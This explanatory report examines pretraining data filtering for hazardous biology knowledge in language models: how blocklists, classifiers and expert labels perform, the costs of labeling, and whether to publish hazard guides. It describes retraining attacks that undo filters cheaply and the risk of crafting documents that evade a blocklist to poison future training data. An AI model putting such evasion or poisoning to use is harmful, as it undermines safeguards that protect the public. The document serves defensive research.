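The text classifier runs only on documents that the blocklist flags, so it can't catch a hazardous document that the blocklist misses. In tests the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but many of these were the same kind of scientific paper that its terms came from. It may do worse on a lecture transcript or a forum post. Its precision was 44% on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were hazardous, and it must be much lower on the web. If 0.5% of a corpus is hazardous, a blocklist that flags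 8.42% of it can't have a precision above about 6%.

### What the experts labeled

O'Brien and colleagues used "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts that are close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless on their own, instead of trying to define hazardous documents themselves. The proxy came from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that subject experts wrote to test models for knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Its biology questions cover six topics, including risky virology, the history of bioweapons, and methods for rebuilding viruses from their genes.

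WMDP also came with two collections of papers. One has 24,453 papers on the proxy topics, including the papers the exam questions were based on. The other has 66,360 papers on general biology, which WMDP's developers sampled by category and screened with keywords. O'Brien and colleagues treated the first collection as hazardous and the second as harmless. They call the papers expert-curated, which is fair, but they don't describe any expert reading each paper and judging it against a written guide. The full set of WMDP questions and datasets, which also covers other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make.

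The text classifier learned from 198,184 documents, and most of them weren't original papers from these collections:

| Source of the training example | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents labeled by collection | 74,272 | 37% |
| Documents that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles | 64,376 | 32% |
| Web documents that Llama had labeled | 59,536 | 30% |

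The rewrites and web documents were included because scientific papers look very different from the rest of the web. The researchers gave Llama written labeling guidelines, under which borderline documents counted as hazardous. They also told it to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the finished filter was on the real corpus, because that would have meant labeling a large number of documents. They found many false alarms in a small random sample of what the filter removed, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a college basketball tournament that COVID had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

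### What filtering did to the models

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on each version of the data. They tested the models' hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the models rated each answer without seeing the other options. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Filter | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
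|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the text classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and text classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. Their general scores barely changed, and adding the text classifier seems to have helped a little by keeping more scientific text. But these averages could easily hide damage to a neighboring subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately, but they left out virology, where one would most expect a filter like this to do harm, because it overlapped too much with the hazard questions.

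The researchers then tried to undo the filter by training the models further on the proxy papers. The filtered models withstood 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best defenses that developers add after training could withstand. Filtering didn't help when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, but a defense that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text did. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

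### Anthropic's filter without expert labels

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labeled documents for testing a filter, so they generated their own. Claude produced harmless documents by answering ordinary science questions, and a version of Claude without refusal training produced harmful ones by answering WMDP questions.

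The researchers compared six methods on this artificial test set. A large Claude model with written rules in its prompt scored best, with an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small one. In one variant, they added the large model as a second check. A model trained on that variant's output did slightly better on the hazard questions than one trained without any filter, even though the variant should have been the most effective filter.

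Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They also suggest that harm may be too subtle to specify in a simple prompt, and that a model learns to recognize it better from labeled examples. If that is right, a hazard guide needs many worked examples as well as rules. It is more certain that a developer should test a filter on real documents with labels that experts have checked.

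Filtering with the small model alone reduced accuracy on the hazard questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. They found no significant loss in other abilities. The Deep Ignorance filters removed about 40% to 50% of the points above chance when the answer options were shown, but the models and questions differed, so this doesn't prove those filters were better. O'Brien, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, was encouraged that both teams reached the same broad conclusion, but found it hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

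### Labels from a virus database

An October 2026 study avoided expert disagreement almost entirely because, as with Restricted Data, nobody had to judge harm. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of prose. A public database already lists the organism each protein comes from, so they could remove all viral proteins, or only those from viruses that infect humans, with a few rules and some manual corrections.

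Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. Broad removal was inefficient. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins.

Even nearly perfect labels gave uneven protection. In the largest model, filtering mainly worsened predictions about mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed, although the filter had removed all of that family's proteins, possibly because the unfiltered model was already poor at these predictions.

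The protection was also cheap to remove, since training the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for less than $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting the data may be the hard part, and point to the cost of WMDP. Protein data isn't hard to get, because most of the sequences are public. For weapons knowledge in prose, the difficulty probably depends on how scattered the documents are, and a published list would make them much easier to collect.

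Filtering is therefore more useful when a developer keeps the weights private, since outsiders then can't retrain the model freely. When the weights are public, filtering mainly stops people who lack the data or skill to retrain the model.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Large developers say much less about their filters. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the big companies were "incredibly secretive" about such work.

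The 2026 statements that are easy to find are just as general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the model's safety document, mentions "safety classifiers" that help keep harmful or sensitive content out of training. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits the mix of pretraining data with some improvements in the model's alignment, which is a different purpose from removing hazardous knowledge. Meta's *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* says the company's protections begin with filtering the data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific, but the filters it describes covered personal data and sexual content, and it leaves detecting individual harms to future work. A commenter on O'Brien's *Shortform* wrote that the Chinese developer Moonshot had reported filtering data for a Kimi model, and thought the results looked weak.

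These statements omit who labeled the examples, what guide the labelers followed, and how many mistakes the filters made. Other developers may have published more.

### How often experts agree

There appears to be no published measure of how often experts agree when they label training documents as hazardous, though one may exist. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report one. The closest figures are for expert agreement on test questions and prompts.

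In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of risky cybersecurity requests, three people rated the same items on an ordered scale. Any two of them gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, but were within one step of each other 86.8% of the time. The average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two people judged whether 500 prompts were harmful. They agreed on 94.4%, with a kappa of 0.82.

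The higher figure is partly due to an easier task, since a yes-or-no question leaves less room to disagree than a scale does. Both sets were also full of suspicious items. In the Arabic sample, both people judged 390 of the 500 prompts harmful. Experts reading borderline virology papers could agree much less often, so a developer should measure agreement on its own documents rather than rely on the figure from either benchmark.

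### The arithmetic of a whole corpus

Imagine a corpus of 400 million documents, about the size of the one in Deep Ignorance, of which 0.5% are hazardous. A filter has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 1,900,000 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harmless | 3,980,000 | 394,020,000 | 398,000,000 |
| Total | 5,880,000 | 394,120,000 | 400,000,000 |

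Only about a third of the flagged documents (32%) are hazardous. An expert who spends five minutes on each document and works 2,000 hours a year would need about 245 years to check the flagged ones and about 16,700 years to read the whole corpus. A long review article would probably take longer than five minutes. Experts therefore can't make the final decision on most documents, even if they see only the flagged ones.

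The damage that the 100,000 missed documents would do is hard to estimate. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that imperfect labels force developers either to keep some dangerous content or to lose useful text. It proposes training the model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in one part of the network, which the developer then erases. In its experiments, this worked better than filtering when some labels were wrong. Labeling errors can still do harm in methods that go beyond filtering. *DETER* (2026) proposes removing hazardous documents from ordinary training and also training the model against some of them. If a harmless paper is mislabeled and used this way, the model loses the paper and may also learn to perform badly on its subject. The *DETER* experiments used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous subjects and models of about a billion parameters at most, and they didn't test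 how many labeling errors the method could tolerate.

### A procedure that a developer could afford

Experts can help far more by improving the filter's rules and examples than by checking its output one document at a time. The table gives a rough estimate of the labeling time for the imaginary corpus, assuming five minutes per label.

| Step | Expert hours | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
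| Write a short guide | 480 | Experts often find that no topic fits, or that two topics conflict |
| Calibrate it on double-labeled documents | 210 | Kappa stays low on new documents after the drafters revise the guide |
| Label training and test documents | 2,170 | Agreement falls over time on documents that two experts label |
| Run the text classifier on the corpus | Very few | It does well on papers but badly on kinds of text it hasn't seen |
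| Review documents near the cutoff | 1,000 | Experts keep reversing the same kind of decision |
| Audit removed and kept documents | 450 | Experts find many harmless documents among those removed, or any hazardous ones among those with low scores |
| Total | About 4,300 | |

This comes to a little over two working years, compared with 245 for checking every flagged document. At $100 an hour, it would cost about $430,000, close to the $476,000 computing contract for the Deep Ignorance training runs. A small laboratory would notice the expense, but a leading developer spends far more on a single model.

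Three experts could draft a guide of 20 to 40 topics in four weeks. A short guide is better to begin with, because experts are more likely to remember it and the calibration rounds will show which topics need more detail.

**Calibration.** Three rounds of blind double labeling, with 300 new documents in each round, take 150 expert hours, and discussing the disagreements might take another 60. The experts could borrow a step from *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests. Three doctoral students in the relevant field assessed each sample and had to identify missing steps and practical obstacles that would stop the procedure from working. This is a good way to tell whether a document would help someone cause harm or only sounds alarming.

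The budget allows for 20,000 training documents, with a second expert labeling 2,000 of them to check for drift. This follows *SalamahBench*, which had one person label each of the remaining 10,254 prompts after a double-labeled sample showed good agreement. Another 2,000 documents form the test set. Two experts should label each of these and settle their disagreements, since errors in test labels are especially misleading. A random sample of 20,000 would contain only about 100 hazardous documents, so most training documents should come from blocklist matches. Some should still be chosen at random to show what the blocklist misses.

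The full filtering run for Deep Ignorance took about a day and a half on 80 processors. It would cost about $12,000 at $4 per processor-hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues used. Before removing anything, the developer should compare the share of flagged documents by source and language. A jump in flagged sports news would have exposed the basketball problem. The Deep Ignorance text classifier learned only from English documents, and translation exercises were among its likely false alarms.

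In a thousand hours, experts can review 12,000 documents near the cutoff, or about 0.2% of those flagged. Correcting only these would change almost nothing. But if the experts notice that stories about the economic effects of a pandemic often score just above the cutoff, they can add a topic for them, label a few hundred examples and retrain the text classifier, which might restore many thousands of documents.

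Labeling a random sample of 400 removed documents takes about 33 hours and measures the filter's precision to within about five percentage points. Kept documents are much harder to audit. Suppose that 80,000 of the 100,000 documents the filter missed are among the 4 million kept documents with the highest scores. A sample of 2,000 from this group would contain about 40 of them, which is enough for a rough estimate. The other 20,000 are scattered among 390 million documents, so a sample of 3,000 would probably contain none.

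Finding none would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1%, or 390,000 missed documents, so the developer could conclude only that recall was probably at least 80%. If a careless expert wrongly marked one harmless document in 1,000 as hazardous, this sample would produce about three false discoveries, which would look like hundreds of thousands of missed documents. A second expert should therefore check every document that an audit marks as hazardous.

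The developer can also look for missed documents by testing the trained model. If it does well on questions about a topic the filter was supposed to remove, some of the source material probably got through, or the model inferred the answers from what remained. *Bergson* (2026) describes a tool that may help distinguish these cases by tracing an ability back to particular tokens in the training data. The tool's developers trained a filtered Deep Ignorance model further on text that was mostly about proxy topics, then used the tool to find the tokens that had contributed most to its biosecurity knowledge. Removing those tokens increased the model's error measure by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. That text was already known to be relevant, so it is unclear how well the tool would find a few hazardous pages in an ordinary corpus.

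### Whether to publish the guide

The best argument for publishing a hazard guide is that outsiders could correct it. A vaccine researcher might see that filtering out a listed topic would remove half the useful literature in the field, and a chemist might notice a missing route to a weapon. Publication would also let developers adopt the same definitions and let the public judge what a company means when it says it filters its data.

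The argument against precise entries is that they would help an attacker. Someone could also use a published blocklist to word a document so that it gets past the filter, perhaps to plant it in a future model's training data.

Researchers have differed on how much of their filtering work to publish. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, code and 100 of their blocklist terms, but redacted the labeling guidelines and withheld the documents their filter removed. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the project, explains that they could be relatively open because proxy knowledge isn't unsafe in itself. A developer filtering for real hazards would have to withhold more. Maiwald and colleagues described which groups of viruses they filtered, but kept the weights, filtered data and retraining code private.

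*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists all its themes in a table with a short description of each. The descriptions cover broad subjects, such as how viruses enter cells, and give no instructions. The indicators that the National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic are a compromise between publishing a guide and keeping it secret. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry group.

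Developers could decide whether to publish each entry in the guide by applying the test they use for documents, which is how much it would add to what an attacker could easily find. "Methods for making a virus more transmissible" adds almost nothing, because anyone would guess that it is on the list. An entry that names an obscure technique and explains that it solves the problem that makes most attempts fail could add a great deal. Developers should publish the first kind of entry, along with the reasons, the default for doubtful cases and the way to object. They should share the second kind only with the labelers, other developers with adequate security, and independent auditors.

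The agreement figures and error rates can be published even if the detailed entries stay secret. A kappa for each broad subject and the share of audited removals that turned out to be harmless would help an attacker very little, but would give outsiders their first real evidence of whether experts can label these documents consistently.
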